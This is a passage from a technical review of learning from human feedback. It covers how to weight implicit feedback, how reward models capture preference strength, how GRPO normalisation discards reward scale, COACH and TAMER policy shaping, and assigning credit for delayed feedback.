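When an agent also has a programmed reward, scaling up only the feedback is no longer harmless because it changes the balance between the two, so someone has to choose how much weight to give the feedback. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested three weights with feedback from brain activity. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. A neural network estimated the probability p of this response, and the feedback was 1 − p.

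A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. Its programmed reward covered only success and collisions. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the brain feedback. The arm improved slowly at 0.1 and moderately but less consistently at 0.4. It learned fastest and reached the highest final return at 0.7.

The best weight could be higher than 0.7, the highest tested. Kim and colleagues suggest that it depends on how reliable the decoder is and how complex the task is, but they didn't vary either one. The brain recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so none of them was reacting to the arm's actual mistakes.

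Kim and colleagues also suggest starting with a low weight, so that the arm explores, and raising it later. Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL instead reduces the trainer's influence over time, which makes sense if the programmed reward fully describes the task and the trainer only speeds up learning. If the person cares about something the programmed reward leaves out, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles, it makes more sense to raise the weight.

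### How strongly does a person prefer one answer?

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because comparisons don't show how strong a preference is. The usual reward model, based on the Bradley–Terry model, gives response A a score r_A and response B a score r_B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training widens the gap between the scores when this probability is too low. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta also asked annotators how much better their preferred response was, and subtracted a margin from r_A − r_B in the training loss, with larger margins for stronger preferences. If the gap is 1, the push to widen it is 0.27 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 1, so training separates the scores further when the preference is strong.

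A margin requires someone to turn "slightly better" and "much better" into numbers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths instead. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, usually within one annotator's work, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. The model can also learn about pairs nobody has compared. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they presumably prefer B to C.

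Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of strength on a dataset with four annotations for each comparison:

| Sign of a strong preference | Effect on an independent benchmark |
|---|---|
| More of the four annotators agree | 3.0 percentage points better than ordinary training |
| The annotator says the preference is clear, not slight | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| The annotator answers quickly | Performed poorly |

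The annotators' own statements are the closest equivalent to differential feedback, but they made no detectable difference. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to noisy self-reports and an uneven mix of labels. Agreement worked best, but it measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strong the preference is, so four people who all have the same slight preference would still agree fully.

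The poor result for response time is surprising because we have a good theoretical reason to expect it to help. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times cost almost nothing to collect and that psychologists have linked them to the strength of preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model in which evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift, v, is the difference in reward between the two responses. If v is 3, the person chooses the better response 95% of the time, and if v is 5, 99% of the time. It would take many choices to tell these apart, but the average response time is about a third shorter when v is 5. If choices count as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly 2v, so choices and response times together recover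 the size of the difference in reward.

A slow answer may also reflect a long text, a slow reader or an interruption. In Kaufmann and colleagues' dataset, annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings, which probably made it hard to tell how long they spent deciding. Response time might work better with a simpler form.

### When training erases the scale

Even if a reward model captures how strong a preference is, the next stage of training may discard that information. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model writes several responses to each prompt. Each response gets a reward, r, which GRPO turns into an advantage:

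A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four responses get rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). For rewards of (10, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the same advantages and the same update. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant multiplies both their differences from the mean and the standard deviation by that constant, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other.

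In GRPO, the relative sizes of rewards within a group still matter if the group has more than two responses. With only two, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), all that matters is which response got the higher reward. GRPO also loses the comparison of reward sizes between prompts. Suppose a trainer gives −10 to a dangerous answer to one prompt and −1 to a clumsy answer to another, and the other three responses to each prompt get 0. The larger penalty then doesn't discourage the dangerous answer any more strongly.

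The advantage also depends on how rare success was among the group's responses. By the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), a reward of 1 gives an advantage of 1.5 when the other three responses in a group of four get 0, and 2.47 when the other seven in a group of eight do.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate trivial differences. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case in which the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. An item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named. The advantage would then no longer reflect agreement between people, which was the most useful measure of strength in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment. Some models in *Many Right Answers* still trained well with the division in place.

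The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the essential difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. Weng, Hu and colleagues also left out the division when they trained models on graded scores for writing and instruction-following (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026).

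The evidence on whether leaving out the division helps is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it improved results when the rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. This makes sense because when all the responses are equally good, any differences in their rewards are noise, and the division enlarges them. But *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit when training a model to call software tools, because without the division the model failed to learn the required output format.

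Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve size for a different reason. Their models earned several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity. When a prompt has two responses and one earns neither reward, adding the rewards before normalising gives the other response an advantage of 0.71, whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a response that earns both gets 1.41. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

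They also found that a larger weight doesn't reliably make a model prioritize a reward. If another reward is much easier to earn, the model may pursue that one anyway. It worked better to give the easier reward only to responses that had already scored well enough on the harder one.

### What differential feedback assumes

Differential feedback requires the trainer to judge how much better an action is, which is harder than judging whether it is better. In the slider study, the sign of people's ratings changed with the dog's history, but the size of the ratings didn't match the advantage. The trainer also has to use the same scale throughout the session, which most of Yu and colleagues' participants didn't do even over 200 short clips.

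MacGlashan and colleagues define the strategy by the degree of improvement but recommend it for highlighting important behaviours. Improvement and importance coincide at the start of training and then diverge. Once the dog reliably avoids the forbidden tiles, avoiding them is just as important but no longer an improvement, so the trainer has to decide whether to base the size of the feedback on importance or improvement.

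Trainers may also use size to express confidence. A +10 on the slider could mean that a step was slightly good, or that it looked very good but the trainer wasn't sure. COACH would treat it as a small improvement in either case. STEADY calls its weights "confidence" but calculates them from the same ratings, so it can't distinguish the two either. To distinguish them, the interface would have to collect separate ratings for how good the step was and how sure the trainer is.

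## When should an action that was praised begin to be penalised?

In policy shaping, the trainer changes the sign of the feedback as well as its size, praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement and penalising it later. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call this "policy dependent shaping" because they use "policy shaping" for any method that uses feedback to adjust the agent's policy directly.

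MacGlashan and colleagues use an example with three actions to show that feedback equal to the advantage can change from positive to negative for the same action. The worst action has a Q of 0, the middle one 1 and the best one 2. The agent already behaves optimally in every other state, so these values stay fixed while its policy in this state changes.

| Probability of worst, middle, best | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
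|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | +0.97 | +1.97 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +1.40 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.97 | −1.97 | −0.97 | +0.03 |

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the advantage of the middle action simplifies to

1 − V = 1 − (p_middle + 2p_best) = p_worst − p_best.

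The sign therefore changes when the agent takes the best action as often as the worst, regardless of how often it takes the middle one.

The switch from praise to penalty comes much later if the middle action is nearly as good as the best. For the virtual dog, the shortest safe route has a return of 4.61, the detour 4.52 and the walk across the forbidden tiles −1.14. If the dog usually takes either the shortest route or the forbidden tiles, a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage should keep praising the occasional detour until the dog takes the shortest route about 98% of the time.

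In the fourth row of the table, the agent has settled on the middle action, which now has an advantage of zero. MacGlashan and colleagues define policy shaping as penalising an action once the agent has made the improvement, but the advantage turns negative only when the agent begins to do something better. The people who penalised the steady dog's habitual detour gave feedback that was closer to this definition than to the advantage.

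### Why praise an imperfect action?

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy shaping always gives the learner a direction to follow, even when there are too many possible policies to search. Suppose a robot should turn by 30°, but its turns vary around an average of 0° with a standard deviation of 5°. It would turn by 30° or more about once in a billion attempts, so a trainer who waited for a correct turn would almost never give any feedback. A trainer who praises turns of 5° or more can raise the average. Once the average reaches 20°, a 5° turn is worse than the robot's average, so the trainer penalises it.

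This works because one parameter, the average, controls all the turns, so praise for a small turn also makes larger ones more likely. In a table with a separate entry for each action, praise for the middle action doesn't make the best one more likely, and under COACH it slightly lowers the preference for every action the agent didn't take, including the best one. The agent behaves better in the meantime, but it still has to find the best action by chance. In a longer task, an imperfect action can also help by taking the agent to states where it can practise the next part.

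### What a reversal does to learners that expect fixed feedback

According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, TAMER assumes that feedback roughly corresponds to an action's Q-value under the trainer's ideal policy, which stays the same while the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that TAMER doesn't support policy shaping.

A TAMER agent that stores its predictions in a table can learn to stop taking an action that was praised. At a learning rate of 0.2, four penalties of −1 turn a prediction of +1 negative, and the agent switches to another action. But the penalties also erase the effect of the earlier praise. If the action is neither the best nor the worst, enough penalties bring its prediction close to −1, which may also be the prediction for the worst action. If something later blocks the best action, the agent has no reason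 to prefer the middle one to the worst.

Overwriting does more damage when similar situations share parameters. Poole and Lee report that TAMER tends to forget and generalise poorly when feedback varies between similar states.

Simulations have given conflicting results on which learners can cope with feedback that follows the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared TAMER, Q-learning and a variant of COACH on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs of each. TAMER had difficulty with such feedback. Q-learning did well, although it had done poorly in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation. The outcome probably depends on the task and the settings as well as on each algorithm's assumptions.

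If a trainer labels an action "right" ten times and then "wrong" ten times, Advise computes a net count of zero, as if the trainer had never judged the action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Advise assumes every label is correct with the same probability C. Under that assumption, half of these twenty labels must be mistakes. A designer who estimated C from them would get 0.5, and Advise would then learn nothing from any of the trainer's labels.

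Deep COACH also has trouble with reversals because it reuses old signals, which it samples at random. If it has stored 20 signals of praise for a detour and the trainer then adds five penalties, on average four out of five signals it samples about the detour will still be praise.

Arumugam and colleagues correct for changes in the policy by multiplying each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This makes it harder for new penalties to undo earlier praise. If the agent was praised for taking a detour when it did so 30% of the time, that praise gets double weight once the agent takes the detour 60% of the time, while a new penalty gets only normal weight. Discarding old signals would help, but they set no limit on how many the agent stored.

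### Penalising too early or too late

Suppose the agent splits its choices almost evenly between the worst and middle actions and hardly ever takes the best. If the trainer gives −1 for both, the feedback doesn't distinguish them, so COACH no longer steers the agent towards the middle one. If the trainer penalises the middle action but has stopped reacting to the worst, the agent returns to the worst.

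COACH's convergence condition allows an early penalty if the trainer preserves the gaps between the actions, for example by giving −2, −1 and 0 for the three actions. On average, this feedback has the same effect as giving the advantage itself. But a single penalty for the middle action only pushes the agent away from it. In the fourth row of the table, where the other two actions are equally likely, the penalty makes both more likely by the same amount. The agent needs feedback on those actions too to learn which one to take instead.

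A trainer who waits too long to start penalising an action has a stronger habit to undo. Suppose a COACH agent has two actions and a learning rate of 0.05, and the trainer gives −1 for the habitual action and nothing for the other. If the agent starts out taking the habitual action 90% of the time, it needs about 100 penalties to bring that down to 50%. If it starts at 99%, it needs about 1,000, because each penalty changes the agent's preferences less when the action is nearly certain.

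On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant of COACH in which feedback changes the preference for the chosen action directly, however likely the action is. With the same learning rate, this variant would need about 44 penalties if the action's probability started at 90%, and 92 if it started at 99%. The TAMER agent needs four, however long it has had the habit. TAMER therefore drops an outdated habit more easily than COACH, even though COACH was designed for changing standards.

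### Letting the algorithm raise the standard

The trainer could instead always rate the three actions 0, 1 and 2 and leave the algorithm to work out what counts as an improvement. For each state, the algorithm keeps a running average b of the ratings f it has received:

b ← b + η(f − b),

where η sets how quickly the average changes. It then updates the policy with f − b instead of f.

If the agent has always taken the worst action, b is 0, and a rating of 1 for the middle action counts as +1. Suppose the agent then switches to the best action. With η = 0.1, b rises above 1 after seven steps, and the same rating for the middle action now counts as a penalty. The penalty approaches −1 as b approaches 2.

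For the policy gradient version of COACH, this has the same average effect as feedback from a trainer who follows the advantage. Raw ratings of 0, 1 and 2 also have that average effect, because COACH's convergence condition allows any offset that is the same for every action, but they would make individual updates vary more. The running average matches V if it keeps up with the agent's policy and the ratings take later consequences into account.

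The equivalence doesn't hold for the TurtleBot variant. The average change in an action's preference there is α × π(s,a) × f, so unadjusted ratings mostly strengthen whatever the agent already does. If the agent takes the middle action 98% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, its preference for the middle action would grow 49 times as fast. Either the trainer or the algorithm therefore has to adjust the standard for praise. If one of them subtracts the average rating, the preference for the best action grows while the preference for the middle one stays the same.

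If the algorithm does this job, the trainer doesn't have to estimate the agent's policy. The agent can also reuse old ratings safely, because a 1 given in the second minute still means the same in the twelfth. People may find fixed ratings easier too. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments judged the dog's ability more accurately than its improvement, although rating overall ability isn't the same as rating a single step.

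If a trainer raises the standard anyway, the algorithm doesn't necessarily subtract it a second time. Feedback equal to the advantage averages to zero over the agent's choices, so the baseline b settles near zero and subtracting it has little effect.

Silence is a bigger problem. If b is 1.5 and the algorithm counts silence as a rating of 0, every step without feedback becomes a penalty of 1.5, so the algorithm has to skip those steps. Fading praise is also a problem, as it is with TAMER. If a trainer who used to give +3 for an action now gives +1, the algorithm at first treats this as −2, and the penalty shrinks as its average falls to +1.

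The algorithm also can't recover distinctions that the ratings leave out. If the trainer has only +1 and −1 buttons and uses them consistently, the middle action must share a rating with either the worst or the best. The trainer can separate it from the worst action by pressing +1 for it early on, and from the best by pressing −1 for it later. Having such a coarse interface strengthens the case for letting the trainer move the standard.

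### Staged training and lures on the TurtleBot

Training in stages doesn't always require the trainer to penalise what they once praised. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the TurtleBot to go back and forth between a pink ball and a cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball when it was in view and turn away when close to it, then did the same with the cylinder. When the trainer put out both objects, the robot trained with COACH alternated between them without further training.

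The trainer used lure training to teach the robot to go to the cylinder. The ball was the lure, and the trainer gave a single +4 when the robot arrived.

| Behaviour | Training | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the ball when far, back away when near | Direct | Learned | Learned |
| Turn away from the ball when far, back away when near | Direct | Learned | Learned |
| Follow the ball | Direct | Learned | Learned |
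| Alternate between ball and cylinder | Two separately taught parts | Learned | Failed |
| Go to the cylinder | Lure | Learned | Failed |

TAMER failed to alternate because it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball. It failed at lure training because it credited each feedback signal only to actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so the reward on arrival couldn't be credited to most of the actions on the way. A TAMER agent with a longer window might have done better. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't train Q-learning or Advise on the robot.

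These results support staged training with COACH, but they don't test policy shaping. The trainer, a co-author, used diminishing returns and differential feedback. Approaching the ball remained part of the alternating behaviour, so the trainer had no reason to start penalising it. The robot also learned to follow the lure and didn't have to unlearn this afterwards.

### Reversals by human trainers

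No study since 2017 appears to have compared human trainers who praise an action and later penalise it with those who keep their feedback fixed. The closest test is in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, for which Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end.

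The dog started next to the door, and participants had to teach it to go right from every tile. A dog that went straight through the door never visited the other tiles. Participants therefore had to get it to walk left first, by rewarding steps to the left or punishing steps to the right, and then teach it to go right instead. An optimal teacher needed 11 steps on average, and participants had up to 40 per dog.

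People taught fairly efficiently when the learner had a high learning rate and a low discount factor, but they still fell short of the optimal teacher. Showing them how possible feedback would change the learner's Q-values helped only slightly.

An action that was praised takes fewer penalties to reverse when the learning rate is high. For a learner that ignores future rewards, one penalty of −1 turns a value of +1 negative at a learning rate of 0.9, but it takes seven at 0.1. Chuang and colleagues proved that a teacher who knows everything about the learner can teach all their Q-learners equally fast, and they take people's better results with some learners as evidence of what people expect of a learner. But their proof lets the teacher give rewards of any size. When the size of rewards is limited, undoing a lesson takes longer at a low learning rate, whatever the trainer expects.

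This experiment tests whether people can reverse their feedback. It doesn't show whether they can choose the right moment to stop praising an imperfect action, because walking left was never an improvement in the dog's behaviour. It only gave the trainer a chance to teach the other tiles.

In Arumugam and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, the trainers mostly penalised wrong actions at the start and needed relatively few positive signals. This is almost the opposite of starting with praise for rough attempts, and it suggests that a trainer can sometimes do without policy shaping. However, the two trainers had co-written the paper, and the agent had only three actions.

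### Judging a policy from its actions

Policy shaping assumes that the trainer can recognise a small improvement, knows what the agent will do next, and can judge the agent's current policy by watching its behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy. Participants in a study by Ho and colleagues tracked a dog's ability well, but only on a tiny grid.

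The way an agent chooses actions can prevent the trainer from knowing whether to praise or penalise them. Suppose one agent has probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 for the worst, middle and best actions, and another has 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The middle action has an advantage of +0.10 for the first agent and −0.10 for the second. If both always take their most probable action, as Deep COACH does, the trainer sees only the middle action and can't tell which agent to praise and which to penalise.

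If the agents choose at random according to their probabilities, a trainer can tell them apart reliably, but only after watching well over 200 choices in that state, and their policies would change in the meantime. With a slider, a mistake here does little harm, because the correct feedback is close to zero. With only +1 and −1 buttons, a trainer who gets the sign wrong sends a full-strength signal in the wrong direction.

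## How does an agent match late feedback to the right action?

Feedback with the right sign and size can still teach an agent the wrong lesson if it arrives late. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to an event, and by then a fast agent has moved on to another action.

Suppose the virtual dog takes a step every 0.3 seconds. It lands on a forbidden tile, and its next step takes it up, off the green. The trainer's −1 arrives 0.4 seconds after the dog landed on the tile, so an agent that applies feedback to its latest action penalises the step that corrected the mistake. A TAMER agent with a learning rate of 0.2 and initial predictions of zero now predicts −0.2 for stepping up from the tile and still predicts 0 for entering it. The next time the dog lands there, it will go in another direction, perhaps onto the next forbidden tile.

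Knox and Stone conclude from experience and from studies of human response times that people can give feedback on single actions if the agent waits several seconds between them, but not if it takes several per second. Even at the faster pace, the agent has an easier problem than one that learns from a programmed reward at the end of a task, because it only has to search the last second or so for the action the trainer meant, rather than its entire history.

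### TAMER: a curve of likely delays

TAMER treats the trainer's reaction time as uncertain. The designer chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely each delay of x seconds is between an event and the feedback on it. If a step began b seconds before the feedback and ended e seconds before it, its credit is

c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx,

which is the area under the curve over the step's interval. This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, so the credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set the density to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster.

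They tested this method on Mountain Car, the simulated problem of driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and the density was uniform from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so its height was 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second. If the feedback arrives just as a step ends, the last four completed steps get these credits:

| Step | Seconds before the feedback | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
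|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

To learn from the signal, TAMER compares it with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions. With a separate prediction for each state and action, the rule becomes

ΔĤ(sᵢ,aᵢ) = α cᵢ [f − Σⱼ cⱼ Ĥ(sⱼ,aⱼ)],

where f is now the feedback received. With α = 0.2 and all predictions at zero, a penalty of −1 lowers the three credited predictions by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. If the trainer only objected to the third-latest step, 62.5% of the blame falls on steps that were fine.

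Repetition can correct blame assigned to the wrong step. If the steps around a mistake vary each time, the feedback the agent predicts for the mistake keeps falling, while each neighbouring step gets only a little of the blame. But if the same correct step always follows the mistake, the agent can't tell from these penalties which of the two the trainer disliked. Misassigned feedback matters less in Mountain Car because the car has to push in one direction for many steps in a row, so feedback credited to the wrong step often still applies to the same action.

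Nineteen people trained the car. On average, their agents earned more total reward over twenty episodes than two versions of a standard learner without a trainer, although one of the standard learners had caught up after about five episodes. The experiment shows that people could train a fast agent this way, but not how much the delay curve helped, because Knox and Stone didn't run TAMER without it for comparison.

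They also give the density gamma(2.0, 0.28), which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. If 0.28 is a scale in seconds, this density places at least a third of the credit on events more than 0.6 seconds old, which the Mountain Car density ignores. It allows for occasional slow reactions while still treating fast ones as more likely.

### COACH: a fixed shift and a fading record

The real-time version of COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on the TurtleBot has no delay curve. It assumes that feedback refers to the decision made six steps earlier. At 33 milliseconds per step, this is a shift of 0.198 seconds, about the fastest a person can react. An eligibility trace then extends the feedback to older decisions. At every step, the algorithm updates the trace e by

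e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a),

where s and a are the state and action from six steps ago, and λ is the share of the old trace that survives each step. When feedback f arrives, the policy's parameters change by αfe.

A decision's weight is multiplied by λ at each step, so it halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ steps. For feedback of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so the weight halved in 13.5 steps, or about 0.45 seconds. A decision that the trainer took 0.8 seconds to respond to therefore kept about 29% of its weight. For feedback of +4, λ was 0.9999, so the weight took 6,931 steps, or about 229 seconds, to halve.

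The larger reward used the slower trace because, in lure training, the trainer wanted to reinforce the robot's whole approach to the cylinder, which took much longer than half a second. The fast trace would have reinforced little more than the stop at the end. Using the slow trace for routine good or bad moves would have been harmful, since a −1 would have discouraged nearly everything the robot had done recently. The controller had no −4 button, so the trainer couldn't penalise a long sequence.

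The slow trace also made +4 far more than four times as powerful as +1. TAMER's credits always add up to 1, but the weights in the fast trace add up to 20, and those in the slow trace to about 300 after ten seconds. If the robot had been repeating one action throughout, a single +4 through the slow trace could change its preference for that action about sixty times as much as a single +1 through the fast one.

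The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, and a decision keeps 70% of its weight in the slow trace after two minutes. The printed algorithm never resets the trace during training. A +4 therefore reinforced the approach to the cylinder along with most of what the robot had done before that, including its mistakes. This does little harm if the robot has mostly behaved well, as it probably had by the time the trainer used the lure.

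### Waiting for the pins to fall

For Atari Bowling, Warnell and colleagues gave Deep TAMER a uniform density over feedback delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. This worked better for the nine people who trained with it than a gamma(2.0, 0.28) density did for the eight who used that. Their explanation is that trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, so the feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

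| Method | Delays that receive credit | Share of credit on events over 2 seconds old |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | 0.2–0.6 s | 0% |
| TAMER, TurtleBot | 0.2–0.8 s | 0% |
| COACH, fast trace | From 0.2 s, halving every 0.45 s | 6% |
| COACH, slow trace | From 0.2 s, halving every 229 s | 98% after two minutes of training |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | 0.2–4 s | 53% |

The gamma density puts only about 1% of the credit on events more than 2 seconds old, so it would have given the throw almost no credit. The groups were small and made up of different people, but the two densities differ so much that the result is easy to believe.

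The wide window makes credit assignment less precise. The game ran at about 20 frames per second, so each signal covers 76 steps and gives each one 1.3% of the credit. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so a typical step falls inside three windows and can receive both praise and blame. This probably matters less in Bowling than it would elsewhere, because only a few decisions per throw affect the score.

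Deep TAMER also uses the credits differently from the 2009 rule. Suppose two steps have a credit of 0.5 each, the agent predicts +2 for one and 0 for the other, and the trainer gives +1. The 2009 rule compares the trainer's signal with the weighted sum of the predictions, which is already 1, so nothing changes. Deep TAMER trains each prediction separately towards +1 and uses the credit only to set how strongly. This lowers the first prediction and raises the second, which erodes a distinction the agent had already learned. Warnell and colleagues chose this approach because they thought it better reflects that a person's signal applies to individual actions. But if the trainer meant the signal for only one of the two steps, the other is also trained towards +1 by mistake.

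Poole and Lee describe another variant, delay-weighted aggregate reward, which MacGlashan and colleagues used for TAMER on the TurtleBot. This method labels each action with the sum of all the signals that could refer to it, each multiplied by the action's credit for that signal. If an action has a credit of 0.375 for one +1 signal and 0.25 for the next +1, its label is 0.625.

### Delayed and missing feedback in simulation

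*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when an agent's assumption about delay is wrong. In an eight-by-eight maze, a simulated trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. This feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1, but the agent treated all three delays as equally likely. In some runs the trainer also gave no feedback on many steps, and in others it stopped permanently after 30 episodes.

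Arakawa and colleagues' algorithm, DQN-TAMER, works much like the action biasing version of TAMER+RL, except that the weight of the feedback shrinks with every step rather than every episode. They compared it with Deep TAMER, with an agent that learned from the programmed reward alone, and with one that added each feedback signal to the reward of the step on which it arrived.

Adding the feedback to the reward helped when there was no delay. With delay, this agent did about as well as the one that received no feedback, which isn't surprising, since 70% of the signals went to a later step than the one they referred to. Arakawa and colleagues claim that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful, but their maze results show only that the benefit disappeared.

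Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used it, especially Deep TAMER. Deep TAMER also stopped improving when the trainer left, because it learned only from the trainer's feedback. DQN-TAMER performed best throughout.

This is only a mild test of a wrong assumption about the delay, because the true delay averaged 0.8 steps, the assumed one averaged 1, and both had a maximum of two steps. The simulated trainer also took no longer to react to difficult moves than to easy ones, although Arakawa and colleagues expected real delays to depend on a person's concentration and the complexity of the situation.

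### Slowing the agent down

If the agent waits long enough between actions, most feedback arrives before the next action. For example, a trainer might see each step as soon as it begins and react after 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. Half of the signals would then arrive during the following step if steps lasted 0.5 seconds, but none would if steps lasted 1 second.

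Moving slowly all the time wastes the trainer's time, though. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, designed a virtual dog that slows down only where it is unsure what to do. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its action choice,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability it assigns to action a being the best one. Entropy is zero when the dog is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. In the simplest version, the time between steps is

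T = T_fast + (T_slow − T_fast) × H.

For example, if T_fast is 0.5 seconds and T_slow is 2 seconds, a dog choosing between two equally likely actions takes a step every 1.54 seconds. Once it is 95% sure of one of them, it takes a step every 0.8 seconds.

Sixty people taught virtual dogs to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. Peng and colleagues report that a dog that adapted its speed outperformed dogs with fixed speeds on several measures, and that people gave more feedback in situations where the dog was uncertain when it slowed down. According to GeekWire's *Virtual robot dog software*, the adaptive dog had the best overall results for accuracy and training time.

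The dog's speed probably helped in more than one way. A slow step gives the trainer more time to respond, makes it clearer which step the response is about, and shows that the dog needs help. Peng and colleagues mainly wanted to encourage feedback, and their comparison can't separate these effects.

The method is weakest when the agent is confident but wrong, because the agent then acts at full speed and the penalty for its mistake is more likely to be assigned to a later step. The task must also allow delays. Knox and Stone point out that slowing a simulation may change the character of the task, and that a helicopter can't pause in flight to allow time for feedback.

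### Feedback at every moment

A button press is a separate event, so the agent has to work out which action prompted it. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the buttons with a window over which the trainer moves a mouse pointer. The pointer's position gives a rating at every time step, on a scale that Ji and Chen describe as running from −1 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the lag is then roughly constant, so they shift all the feedback back by one fixed delay instead of spreading it over several actions. They used the same delay in all their studies, partly because earlier papers had disagreed about the right window. They add the shifted rating to the programmed reward. In the DQN-TAMER maze, this method lost its benefit when the agent ignored delay.

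A constant shift is more plausible for a moving pointer than for a button. When behaviour changes gradually, neighbouring ratings are similar, so an error of a step or two makes little difference. The error matters more after a sudden change, because the pointer still shows the old rating until the trainer reacts and moves it. If the trainer looks away, the pointer keeps sending its last rating, whereas an unpressed button sends nothing.

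Fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithm each gave ten minutes of feedback on three games: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent at hide-and-seek. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings, then gave feedback in their place for another ten minutes of training. This raised the success rate by up to 30% over an agent that learned from the programmed reward alone.

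Fifty trainers is a large sample for this field, where many studies have fewer than ten. But GUIDE changed several things at once, including the range of the ratings, how often they arrived and how the agent combined them with the reward. The result therefore supports the system as a whole but provides little evidence about whether a constant delay is accurate.

### When the person waits on purpose

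Feedback may be late because a person reacts slowly. A person may also notice a small error and wait to see whether the agent corrects it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies this in a form of imitation learning where an expert supervises a robot and takes control when it goes wrong. The robot learns by copying what the expert does next. The expert gives no praise or penalties, but the robot still has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the problem.

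A robot learns from late interventions how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. If a driver takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to swerve away from trees rather than to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated walking humanoid and a simulated expert, using datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert intervened early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long delay.

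Blaming everything that happened before the intervention didn't work. When they labelled all the states in the preceding 30 steps as bad, performance was poor, probably because many of those states were fine. They instead asked the expert how late each intervention had been, on a four-point scale:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious one, such as a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
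3. It was about to fail without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or it was too late to prevent the failure.

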